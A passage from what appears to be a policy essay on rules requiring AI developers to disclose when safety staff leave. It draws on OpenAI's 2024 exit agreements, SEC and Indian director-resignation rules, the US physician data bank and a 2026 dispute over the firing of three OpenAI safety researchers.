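The money usually comes with two kinds of clause. A non-disclosure clause forbids the departing employee from revealing confidential information, which may include the agreement itself. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and based only on public facts.

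The parties can also negotiate what to call the departure. An employee facing dismissal may want the record to show that she resigned, because the next employer will ask. A company with a duty to report resignations might prefer "mutual separation", and she would probably accept that too. If neither wants a filing, nobody who knows the facts has a reason to complain that the company didn't make one.

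### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's old exit paperwork threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the terms back to 2017. The threat was much stronger than one to withhold severance, because employees had already earned the shares as pay. Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

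At least some leavers had only seven days to decide whether to sign the agreement, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. The ban on acknowledging it explains why outsiders took so long to find out. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a post that AIWI cites, but the terms became public only after Kokotajlo refused to sign and said so.

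Vox published its investigation on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents later leaked to Vox carried his signature and those of other senior executives.

Within a week of the investigation, OpenAI wrote to former employees to withdraw most of the terms. According to NBC Los Angeles, it promised:

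- not to cancel vested equity, whether or not the person had signed
- to take non-disparagement clauses out of its standard exit paperwork
- to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the clause was mutual

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The release excluded those with mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. A junior engineer is unlikely to have the bargaining power to get such a promise, so the people still bound may have included some of the most senior leavers, who would have had the most to tell a regulator. OpenAI also left ordinary confidentiality duties in place. Kokotajlo said that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined.

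Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1, would not enforce the old ones, and would let people say they had signed. Employees there probably had less to lose by refusing, since someone who turns down a severance offer normally loses the severance but keeps the shares she already owns.

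Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a duty to disclose departures would have worked badly. Suppose OpenAI had filed a notice giving "personal reasons" for a departure and the regulator had telephoned the leaver to check. If she followed the agreement as written, she could neither criticise the company nor explain why she couldn't.

### What the law says about these clauses now

OpenAI gave up its terms voluntarily. As Bullock and Arnold point out, its promise did not change the law that had allowed the company to propose those terms, and any other developer could have drafted the same ones.

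California has since limited developers' power to silence employees by contract. Section 1107.1 of its Labor Code, which SB 53 added, says that a frontier developer "shall not make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports. According to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, these reports may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. National Law Review's summary says the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

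A developer may therefore still pay a leaver not to criticise it in a newspaper, but not to keep a catastrophic danger from the attorney general. Much of what a regulator would want to hear about a departure falls between these two cases. A tester who thought the company had cut her evaluation from six weeks to two for no good reason might not have reasonable cause to believe that anyone was in danger, and the company might have broken no law. California's protection would not clearly cover her answer if a regulator asked why she had left.

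Older laws offer limited protection. California gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, but a seven-day deadline like OpenAI's would normally include five business days. California also bars employers from using the agreement to stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. A federal securities rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law, but AIWI found no public record of any action that followed.

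The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by preventing any contract from waiving the rights it creates. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for expanding it. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three big federal AI bills would override stronger state laws, so California's ban would remain in force.

### Doctors who resign under investigation

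Hospitals and doctors have negotiated quiet departures for decades, and have continued to do so since 1990 under a federal law meant to expose such departures. The National Practitioner Data Bank is a confidential US government register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Hospitals must check it before granting a doctor clinical privileges, the right to treat patients there.

The register's rule on resignations is much better drafted than the simple rule. A hospital must report doctors who leave while under investigation for incompetence or misconduct, and those who give up privileges in return for the hospital not investigating. It must report them even if the exit is called voluntary. Under the government's guidance, it must also report a resignation when the doctor didn't know about the investigation.

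When a doctor stays at a hospital, the law requires the hospital to report a restriction on the doctor's privileges because of competence or conduct only if it lasts more than 30 days. Later employers will see a surgeon's 31-day suspension in the register, but not a 29-day one.

Hospitals have filed far fewer reports than the government expected. In *Hospital Peer Review and the National Practitioner Data Bank*, Laura-Mae Baldwin and colleagues (1999) found that only about a third of 4,743 hospitals reported any action against a doctor's privileges between 1991 and 1995. In *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, Alan Levine and Sidney Wolfe (2009) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that nearly half of hospitals had never filed a report by the end of 2007, after 17 years. Hospitals together averaged about 650 reports a year, while the government had predicted 5,000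 a year before the register opened.

Some of these hospitals may have had nothing to report. A rural hospital with a dozen doctors could go many years without a serious case, and the prediction of 5,000 was a guess. But 650 reports a year among roughly 5,800 hospitals is about one per hospital every nine years. If every hospital had been equally likely to file, only about 15% would have had no report after 17 years. Differences in size must explain part of the gap between 15% and the actual figure of nearly half, but probably not all of it.

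Levine and Wolfe also described hospitals that kept discipline short enough to stay under the threshold. The register doesn't record suspensions of 30 days or less, so nobody can use it to count these cases. The evidence for this tactic is therefore weaker than the evidence for low reporting in general, although the incentive is clear.

AI developers would have some of the same opportunities. The resignation rule for doctors applies only if the hospital has opened an investigation or agreed not to, and a tactful conversation before anyone opens a file may leave no record of either. A rule covering people who left while a safety objection was pending would have the same weakness, because the company decides what counts as a pending objection. The 30-day threshold shows a similar problem with paid leave. If the law required a notice only when a safety researcher had been on leave for more than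 30 days, some companies would usually keep the leave just under that limit.

### Choosing the date

A company that accepts that it must file can still influence when it does so, most effectively by delaying the formal end of the job. Suppose that Ruth, who tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives notice on March 1, 2027. The company cuts off her access to the model on March 5. She spends another week handing over her work and stops on March 12, but her agreement keeps her on the payroll until May 28. On April 6, the company releases the model she was testing.

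| What starts the clock | Date | Last day to file | Position relative to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | March 1 | March 15 | 22 days before |
| Loss of access | March 5 | March 19 | 18 days before |
| End of duties | March 12 | March 26 | 11 days before |
| End of payroll | May 28 | June 14 | 69 days after |

Any of the first three dates would give the regulator some time to ask about the tests before the release. If the fourth date counted, the public would have been using the model for nearly ten weeks before the regulator heard of the departure. The company need not have planned this delay, because paying people through a notice period is a common courtesy. The simple rule doesn't say which date counts, so the company's lawyers could choose the last one without hiding anything.

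Someone could also leave before the company adds them to its list of safety staff. If the company updated the list twice a year, a person who joined in January and left in May might never appear on it. Stays this short do happen, as Coxon was at Anthropic for four months. A duties test would still cover someone who was never listed.

Layoffs can also hide safety departures. If a developer cuts 300 jobs, 12 of them held by safety staff, news coverage will focus on the total. Under the simple rule, the company would file nothing, because nobody resigned. Even with a better definition of departure, the 12 notices could look like part of an ordinary cost cut. The regulator should be able to spot a disproportionate cut if the filing gives the percentages of all staff and of safety staff laid off. If those are 10% and 20%, the regulator can ask why safety staff were cut at twice the overall rate.

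Finally, a company can file when few people are likely to notice. US companies must announce important events to investors on a form called an 8-K. *Are Managers Strategic in Reporting Non-Earnings News?* (Benjamin Segal and Dan Segal, 2016) found that managers tended to release bad news in these filings when investors were paying less attention, for example after the market had closed. A deadline of ten business days would give companies plenty of chances to do this, since it would normally include two Friday evenings.

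It is less certain whether the tactic works. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet (2009) found in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* that share prices initially reacted about 15% less to earnings news released on a Friday, and that more of the reaction came later. Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko (2016) disputed this in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, arguing that companies that choose Fridays get a weaker reaction whichever day they announce. A regulator that receives a confidential notice on a Friday will still read it on Monday, so filing when attention is low matters mainly if notices are public. The regulator could then remove most of the benefit by publishing all notices on one fixed day each month.

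India has tried to control when auditors resign. After a series of auditors quit listed companies mid-year, its securities regulator ruled in October 2019 that an auditor must finish certain work before resigning. An auditor who resigns within 45 days after a quarter ends must first report on that quarter's accounts. One who resigns later must also report on the next quarter, and one who has already signed off the first three quarters must complete the whole year's audit.

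The rule stops an audit firm from leaving just before it would have to sign off on bad figures. It would work badly for an individual safety researcher. An audit firm can assign other partners to an engagement it wants to leave, but a tester who resigned because she thought a model unsafe would have to stay and help finish the assessment she objected to. An AI law could still address the problem of unfinished work by letting the tester leave at once and requiring the developer to tell the regulator which evaluations she had left incomplete, who would finish them and whether the release date had changed.

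### Defining the event and starting the clock

Most of these gaps would close if the law required a filing whenever a person stops performing a covered role, for any reason, instead of only when the person "resigns". This change would cover all six rows of the first table and make the Zoph case easy to classify. The company would still have to say whether it regarded the event as a resignation, a dismissal or something else, but it would have to file whatever its answer.

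Financial regulation offers good precedents for defining a departure. Britain's financial regulator requires a firm to report within seven business days when a senior manager stops performing a regulated function. American listed companies must report when certain top executives retire, resign or are "terminated from that position". The SEC's staff read this to include an officer who stays at the company but loses the duties of the post.

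The number of notices would rise but remain manageable. The developer with 60 safety staff would issue 24 notices a year, or about one a fortnight, if nine people left, ten moved to other work and five went on long paid leave. The ten transfers would add almost no work if the company already had to explain every removal from its list of safety staff, because one form could serve for both.

Leave is the hardest part to get right. A researcher who is having a baby or being treated for cancer has stopped performing her role, but her employer should not have to report it. The law could exempt parental and medical leave for as long as the company keeps the job open, and require a notice whenever the company puts someone on leave. For other leave, it could add up the days over a year, so that three absences of 20 days counted as 60. A manager might still press an unhappy tester to call her absence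 medical, but preventing that would mean collecting health information about everyone else, which seems worse than leaving the gap open.

The filing period should start on the earliest of the dates when either side gives notice, when the person loses the access that the role requires, or when her safety duties end. Ruth's employer would then have to file by March 15. The payroll date would no longer matter, so a long paid notice period would lose most of its usefulness as a way to delay filing.

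Each date needs a little care:

- **Notice** should mean a decision, whether or not anyone writes it down. The SEC takes this approach for executives and does not count mere discussions about leaving. Zoph's reported remark on Monday that he was considering leaving would not have started the clock, but his dismissal on Wednesday would have.
- **Loss of access** is the easiest to check, because computer systems record it. The law should ignore short interruptions, such as a lost laptop or a security check, or the regulator will receive notices about people who were back at work the next morning.
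- **End of duties** is the vaguest. A manager can take work away from someone gradually, and no single day marks the end. It is still worth including for the person who keeps her title and her password but has had nothing to test since January.

One drawback of an early clock is that the company would have to report an employee's departure while she might still be telling her colleagues or negotiating with a new employer. Some people will also change their minds, and the company would then need to withdraw the notice. Both problems are much smaller if the notice goes to the regulator in confidence. An early clock also doesn't cover the weeks of bargaining before a mutual separation, as long as the employee keeps working normally, so a company could draw those talks out until after a release. But she would still have her job and her access during that time, and could go to the regulator herself.

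The law should also void any clause in the agreement that limits what a leaver may tell the regulator about her departure or her safety work, even if she doesn't believe that a catastrophe is likely or that the company has broken the law. That would cover the tester whose evaluation shrank from six weeks to two. The rule should also apply to former employees and contractors, whom Ganz and Koch would include in whistleblower protection generally. Companies could keep their ordinary trade secret protection against everyone except the regulator, which would have to keep those secrets confidential.

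A frightened leaver may obey a clause that no court would enforce, so voiding the clause is not quite enough. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people even when the company would lose. The law could therefore require every separation agreement to state on its first page that the leaver may speak to the regulator, and require the company to attach a copy of the agreement to its notice. A regulator that reads the agreements would see illegal clauses and unusual payments, such as a year's salary for someone who had worked there for five months.

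None of this would make a departing employee want to talk. A company could still pay her generously, keep her shares vesting through an adviser post and part on friendly terms, without using any illegal clause. Ganz and Koch want courts to compensate whistleblowers for equity they lose through retaliation, which would help someone whose employer takes her shares away. It would not help someone who still hopes to be invited back, or who needs the company's permission to sell shares that have no public market.

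## Whether the duty should depend on the reason for leaving

The simple rule requires a notice only when someone leaves "because of a disagreement about safety". This condition spares the regulator notices it has little use for, such as one about a tester who moved to be near her parents. It is also the hardest part of the rule to apply. Company records include a person's title and last day of work, but only she knows why she left, and she may explain it differently to her manager, her friends and herself.

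### Four versions of a reason

Suppose Marta tests whether a developer's models could help someone make a dangerous virus. In March the company skips one of her tests to meet a release date. She objects at a team meeting and loses the argument. In April a rival offers her $150,000 a year more, and she resigns.

| Version of the reason | In Marta's case |
|---|---|
| Her actual reasons | The skipped test and the money |
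| What she tells the company | "An exciting opportunity elsewhere" |
| What the company knows | Her team leader remembers the objection, but the personnel department has only her letter |
| What the public hears | A post thanking her colleagues |

The simple rule leaves open which version of Marta's reasons counts. If her actual reasons count, only Marta can check them. If the law goes by what she tells the company, whether a notice is due depends on her wording, and the company can make a polite letter part of her severance deal. If it goes by what the company knows, the company has a motive to avoid finding out why she left. If it goes by her public statements, the notices would mostly give the regulator information it already had from the news.

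Mixed motives cause trouble even if Marta is completely honest. Courts often decide whether one thing caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. Suppose Marta left because the company skipped the test and a rival made her an offer, and neither reason would have been enough alone. She would not have left without the disagreement, so a notice is due. Now suppose she was a little angrier and the offer a little better, so that either would have been enough alone. She would have left even without the disagreement, so no notice is due, although she cared more about the skipped test than in the first case. Marta may not know which case is hers.

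Changing the standard would only replace one problem with another. If the disagreement had to be her main reason for leaving, the company would point to the $150,000. If it only had to be a contributing reason, the company might have to file for almost everyone who left the team, because raising objections is part of safety staff's job.

### The American rule for company directors

Since 1979, whether a listed company in the United States must disclose a disagreement with a departing director has depended partly on why the director left. At first, a company had to disclose a disagreement only if the director left because of it, described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. When the SEC replaced this rule in 2004, it acknowledged that disclosure had depended entirely on the director. Gerdes reports in *Boardroom Brawls* that the SEC had proposed a broader version in 1978,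 backed down when companies objected and returned to it after the Enron scandal.

The newer rule is Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. It applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election "because of a disagreement with the company, known to an executive officer" about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company must then describe the circumstances that management believes caused the departure "in whole or in part", which deals with mixed motives better than the simple rule does. If the director has written to the company about those circumstances, the company must publish the letter whether or not the director asks. The director may also respond to the company's description in a letter, which the company must file.

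The rule works best when a director wants to be heard. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, describes how Jared Dourdeville left Harley-Davidson's board in April 2025 with a five-page letter about his "grave concerns", which an SEC filing made public. When a director writes nothing, the company has much less to publish and can more easily decide that there was no disagreement.

The SEC's requirement that an executive officer know of the disagreement is fairly easy to meet when a director leaves, because directors meet the chief executive several times a year. Marta's objection reached her team leader, but she may never have spoken to an executive officer, a term that roughly covers the president and the heads of the main divisions and policy functions. If an AI law included the same requirement, the company would not have to report many of the disputes that testers have with their managers.

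### Tom Perkins and Hewlett-Packard

In the best-known test of the rule, the company's leaders had witnessed the disagreement. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist, sat on the board of Hewlett-Packard, which had been investigating leaks to the press. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), the board met on May 18, 2006 and learned which director was responsible. Perkins argued repeatedly that someone should have spoken to the man privately. After about 90 minutes, the board voted by secret ballot to ask the director to resign. Perkins repeated his objections, resigned and walked out. The chief executive and the company's top lawyer were at the meeting, and the minutes recorded his "strong objections to the process".

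Hewlett-Packard announced the resignation in a press release the next day and reported it to the SEC on May 22, but mentioned the disagreement in neither. On its lawyers' advice, it had concluded that Perkins disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company about its operations, policies or practices. It disclosed more in September, after Perkins and SEC staff began asking questions. The SEC found that the dispute concerned corporate governance and the company's policies on sensitive information, so the May filing should have described it. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. Associated Press' *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) reported that the company paid no fine and only agreed not to break the reporting rules in future.

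Few disagreements will be better documented, yet the company decided that the reason condition did not apply. Its lawyers may have acted in good faith, since Perkins really was angry with the chairman. A developer's lawyers could read the words "about safety" just as narrowly. They could truthfully call Marta's objection a dispute about the release schedule, or about how to spend a limited testing budget. Perkins also had the standing to challenge the filing, whereas a tester looking for her next job might prefer not to challenge one.

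In the United States, a listed company must report every director's departure, and must disclose more if there was a disagreement. Investors therefore knew in May that Perkins had gone, even though they didn't know why. Under the simple rule, the company, following the same legal advice, would have reported nothing.

### Stated reasons and later events

Companies almost never attribute a resignation to a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 54,404 filings from 2016 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, and the companies attributed four of them to a disagreement. These figures slightly overstate how often companies leave disagreements unreported, because the SEC requires reasons only for directors and many resignations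 don't involve a dispute. But even if three-quarters of the resignations were by executives, four disagreements would be only about 0.4% of the directors' resignations.

Some companies may have left real disagreements out of their filings. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company's filing cited no disagreement. Eckstein and Granov point to later reports that he was frustrated with Meta's plans for the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds, and had said so at a board meeting before he left. He may still have left for other reasons, and a regulator would struggle to prove that he hadn't. Their other example, a Tesla chief accounting officer who quit within a month, is weaker because the rule did not require Tesla to give an officer's reasons.

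Directors have their own motives for being vague about why they leave. They may own shares in the company, and other boards may not want a known troublemaker. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the boardroom*, studied outside directors who publicly announced their resignations. About half said they were "busy", and the firms they left tended to show some weakness in performance.

*Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared the reasons that independent directors gave for resigning with what happened to their companies afterwards. Independent directors don't work for the company or have close ties to it. They were more likely to resign when they had a strong reputation to protect and when the company was heading for weak results. The evidence suggested that they hid their real reasons by giving harmless ones that nobody could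 verify. Investors reacted badly to such resignations, but less badly than the companies' later results justified.

It is less clear whether a vague reason is itself a warning sign. In an early draft, Bar-Hava and colleagues found no relation between the type of reason and the company's later performance, but resignations of every type were associated with more lawsuits. Their later draft linked ambiguous, unverifiable or missing reasons to poor results. If either draft is right, a regulator that investigated only when the stated reason sounded alarming would miss much of the trouble.

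The stated reason may not be necessary. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) ignored what directors said and looked only at who left and when. It covered 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 American firms between 1999 and 2010. The economists used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on facts such as age, other appointments, attendance at meetings and the firm's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the estimated chance of staying was above 75%, and about 30% of departures met that test.

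The table shows what happened in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

| Event | Share of all firm-years with the event | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

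The economists also checked whether losing a good director had caused the trouble. They looked at the deaths of 124 directors, who could not have timed their departures to avoid a scandal. These deaths did not lead to more bad events, so it is more likely that the other directors left because they expected trouble.

These results give some support to a trigger that ignores reasons, but they also show its limits. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no link between departures and later bad events until they separated surprise departures from retirements. The link was also modest, since roughly 22 firms in 100 had a bad event after a surprise departure, compared with an average of about 19. A regulator for AI developers would have far fewer departures to learn from, and could not use retirement age to sort them at companies where hardly anyone is over 60. The regulator might do better with facts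 such as a half-finished evaluation, or a resignation two weeks before a large block of shares was due to vest.

### India's demand for detailed reasons

India kept the requirement to state a reason and tried to make directors more honest about it. When an independent director resigns from a listed company, the company must publish the director's detailed reasons within seven days. The director must also confirm that there are no other material reasons. If a director writes "other commitments" and another material reason later emerges, the regulator can point to a false statement rather than just an incomplete one.

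In practice, the confirmation can easily become just another sentence in the resignation letter. When India's National Stock Exchange emailed an independent director in February 2021 to ask about his resignation, he replied the next day that there were "no other material reasons other than personal reasons" (Sharma, 2021). A filing by Race Eco Chain (2023) gave a "personal reason" for a director's exit and added that there was no other. Excellence Enablers, an Indian governance consultancy, describes a director who cited personal reasons when she resigned after someone threatened her with physical harm. When friends asked why, she replied that protecting one's life and liberty is a personal reason.

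Ajay Tyagi, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), urged directors to go beyond "cryptic" explanations, according to the newspaper DT Next. But in September 2025, Banka and Chaliawala (2025) reported in the business newspaper *Mint* that only 22 independent directors had voiced disagreements with management when resigning in the previous six years. That is about one in 140 of the more than 3,100 who had left for reasons other than death, retirement or the end of a term. Nobody knows how many of the others had a disagreement to report, so the figures can't show how often directors broke the rule, but they don't suggest that the rule made candour common.

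In March 2021 SEBI proposed to discourage directors from giving easy answers about why they resigned. Those who cited personal reasons or other commitments would have had to wait a year before joining another board. SEBI did not adopt this proposal when it changed its rules later that year. It instead required companies to publish the resignation letter, and imposed a one-year wait only on independent directors who wanted to return as executives of the same company or a related one.

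The abandoned proposal would have punished people who told the truth about a sick parent along with those who were hiding a dispute. It would be much harsher for AI staff than for company directors, who usually have other income. A researcher who had to wait a year before joining another developer would lose a year's pay, so she might stay in a job she objected to.

Candour about a resignation can backfire. Atanu Chakraborty resigned as part-time chairman of HDFC Bank in March 2026, saying that practices at the bank did not match his values but giving no details. Board Stewardship's *SEBI Chairperson Tuhin Kanta Pandey Highlights Role Of Independent Directors* reports that Pandey, who chairs India's securities regulator, responded by warning independent directors against vague statements, and that the regulator would examine the circumstances of the exit. He made the remarks at a conference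 in April, according to *Sebi to focus on capacity building of independent directors* (2026), a notice from India's accountancy institute, ICAI. The regulator had good reason to want details. But Chakraborty had disclosed more than most resigning directors do, and he would probably have attracted less criticism if he had written "personal reasons".

### The reward for not asking

India's rule relies on the reason the director gives, while the American rule relies on what the company knows. A company can partly control what it knows by choosing what to ask. If a developer must report only the disagreements it knows about, its lawyers may advise against asking departing testers open-ended questions. The personnel department could send Marta a form with boxes for pay, location, career and family. She would truthfully tick "pay", and the company would have a signed record of a reason unrelated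 to safety.

A law can require companies to find out why safety staff leave. The SEC's staff faced a similar problem with a rule on disclosing certain debts that other parties' transactions could create for a company. When asked how a company could disclose something it didn't know about, they answered that it must maintain procedures for collecting the information it has to report. This works fairly well for debts because they come with contracts. An AI law could likewise require every developer to interview departing safety staff, but it could not require those staff to be frank.

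Two studies suggest that exit interviews are an unreliable guide to why people leave. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso, 1985) compared what people said on leaving with what they said about 18 months later. At the exit interview, 38% blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisors. Later, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisors. *Measurement of Reasons for Resignation of Professionals* (John Hinrichs, 1975) compared interviews by the employer with a questionnaire and with interviews by an outside consultant, and found that people revealed more dissatisfaction to the consultant.

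Both studies are old, and neither involved AI companies. The later answers may also be wrong, since people may come to resent a former boss or forget how much they wanted the raise. But the change in answers is plausible, because someone who is about to need a reference has good reason to blame the pay, and Marta's complaint about the skipped test is a criticism of a manager's decision. A regulator would probably learn more by contacting her itself after she had left than by reading the company's interview notes.

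### Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

It can be unclear whether a reason condition applies even when the person leaving explains why and the company responds. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. That December, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Cunningham had told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Zeff's sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy.

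Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was both a research institution and the company putting the technology into the world. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

Cunningham had put his concern in writing and a senior executive had answered it, so the facts that usually cause trouble were fairly clear. If an exit-disclosure duty had been in force and had covered his job (the duties test proposed earlier would have excluded it), the company would have had to decide whether his message described a disagreement about safety.

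A dispute about what economists may publish could reasonably be called a safety dispute, because mass unemployment would be a serious harm and a company that suppressed research on it would be hiding a risk. But "safety" in the AI laws mostly means catastrophes such as a biological attack or the loss of control over a model, so the dispute looks more like one about academic freedom. Kwon's memo suggests a third description, a disagreement about what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. A company that preferred not to file could sincerely use either of the last two descriptions.

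A broader phrase, such as the SEC's "operations, policies or practices", would probably cover Cunningham, but it would also cover a tester who resigned over the rules on working from home. Hewlett-Packard's lawyers found a gap even in the SEC's phrase.

### Dropping the reason from the trigger

Alternatively, the duty could apply to every departure from a covered role, replacing "because of a disagreement about safety" with "for any reason". A company could then no longer avoid a notice by negotiating the wording of a letter, skipping the exit interview or interpreting "about" narrowly. Marta's departure would require a notice whether she left because of the test, the money or both.

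Requiring disclosure whatever the reason for leaving would also be kinder to the departing employee. If the duty covered only departures over safety, every notice would tell future employers that its subject had fallen out with her employer over safety. If it covered all departures, a notice would show only that she had left. Since some notices would be about people who moved for better pay, future employers would have less reason to assume she had left over safety.

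A duty that applies whatever the reason for leaving would produce many uninformative notices. Most would concern better offers, internal transfers and other routine changes, and the regulator would have to decide which ones to follow up. The data on directors suggest that it should look for departures that are surprising given the circumstances, and a developer can report many of those circumstances without guessing at anyone's motives. The duty would also still need enforcement. Fahlenbrach and colleagues noted that some firms failed to file the required notices of directors' departures even after the SEC began to require them for all directors in 2004.

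Privacy is the more serious objection. A researcher who resigns because she has cancer has done nothing that concerns a regulator, and if the duty depended on the reason for leaving, the regulator would never receive her name. While preparing its 2004 rules, the SEC proposed that companies explain why their top officers had left. Commenters warned that this would embarrass people who were ill, and that an officer who disputed the company's explanation might sue it for defamation. The SEC agreed, and its final rule for officers required companies to report only that the officer had left, and when.

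The same approach would suit AI safety staff better than either extreme. The duty would apply whatever the reason for leaving, and the company would not have to reveal an illness or a divorce in its notice. The regulator could then send everyone who left the same short letter, inviting them to explain in confidence if they wanted to. Marta could write back about the skipped test without her former employer having to decide whether it counted. The researcher with cancer could ignore the letter, and the regulator should not treat her silence as suspicious.

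A legislature that still wanted reasons to matter could use them to set the deadline. A developer might have ten business days to report an ordinary departure but only two if the person had raised a safety objection in the past year. Companies would argue about what counted as an objection, as Hewlett-Packard did about what counted as a disagreement. But a company that wrongly decided there had been none would file eight business days late, whereas if the duty itself depended on the reason, it would not file at all. The shorter deadline would again identify the people who had objected, at least to the regulator. If the ten-day limit is working, the extra speed is probably not worth that.

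## The company's account of a departure, and rules for the reply

Even if the duty to disclose no longer depends on why someone left, the rule still has to settle what the notice should contain. The simple rule requires the notice to state the reason, and because the company writes the notice, it chooses which reason to give. It can give staff and journalists the same account weeks before the notice, when the person who left may still be looking for a lawyer.

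### Speaking before the leaver does

Pre-emptive characterisation means that a company gives its account of a departing employee, often alleging misconduct or poor performance, before the employee speaks. The account may be true or false. Speaking first helps the company because people who have already heard that a researcher broke the rules will probably take whatever she says next as an excuse.

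If a company is honestly reporting real misconduct, it would have dismissed the employee for the same conduct, and described it in the same words, even if she had never raised a safety concern. Outsiders can rarely check either point. Honest employers also tend to be vague, for legal reasons and to protect witnesses. If honest and dishonest employers are equally likely to say "she violated our policies", the phrase doesn't help a regulator tell them apart.

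The company's account and the employee's can also both be true. Suppose forty employees keep work documents on their home laptops, against the rules, and the company dismisses only the one who criticised a launch. Its accusation is accurate, but the dismissal still looks like retaliation, which a regulator would see only if it knew about the other 39. Conversely, an employee who expects to be dismissed for real misconduct can quickly raise a safety concern so that any dismissal looks like punishment for raising it.

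### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the firings on October 1. That day OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it described a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 it added that the investigation had been thorough and the policies clear, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did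 not publicly say what information the three had mishandled, or how.

The researchers replied on October 8 in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintained that they had acted within their jobs and the working norms of the time. They answered the accusations one at a time:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. The letter replies that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its policies as it went, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
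- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

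The researchers also denied leaking material for an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumours of an accusation about a board-level memo, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

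The *Journal* reported more details on October 22, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* summarises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as unapproved. The company told the *Journal* that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and its public statement had not mentioned the app.

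OpenAI had some reason to worry about keeping its secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. It also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That case doesn't implicate the three researchers, but it might make any company stricter about whom its employees talk to.

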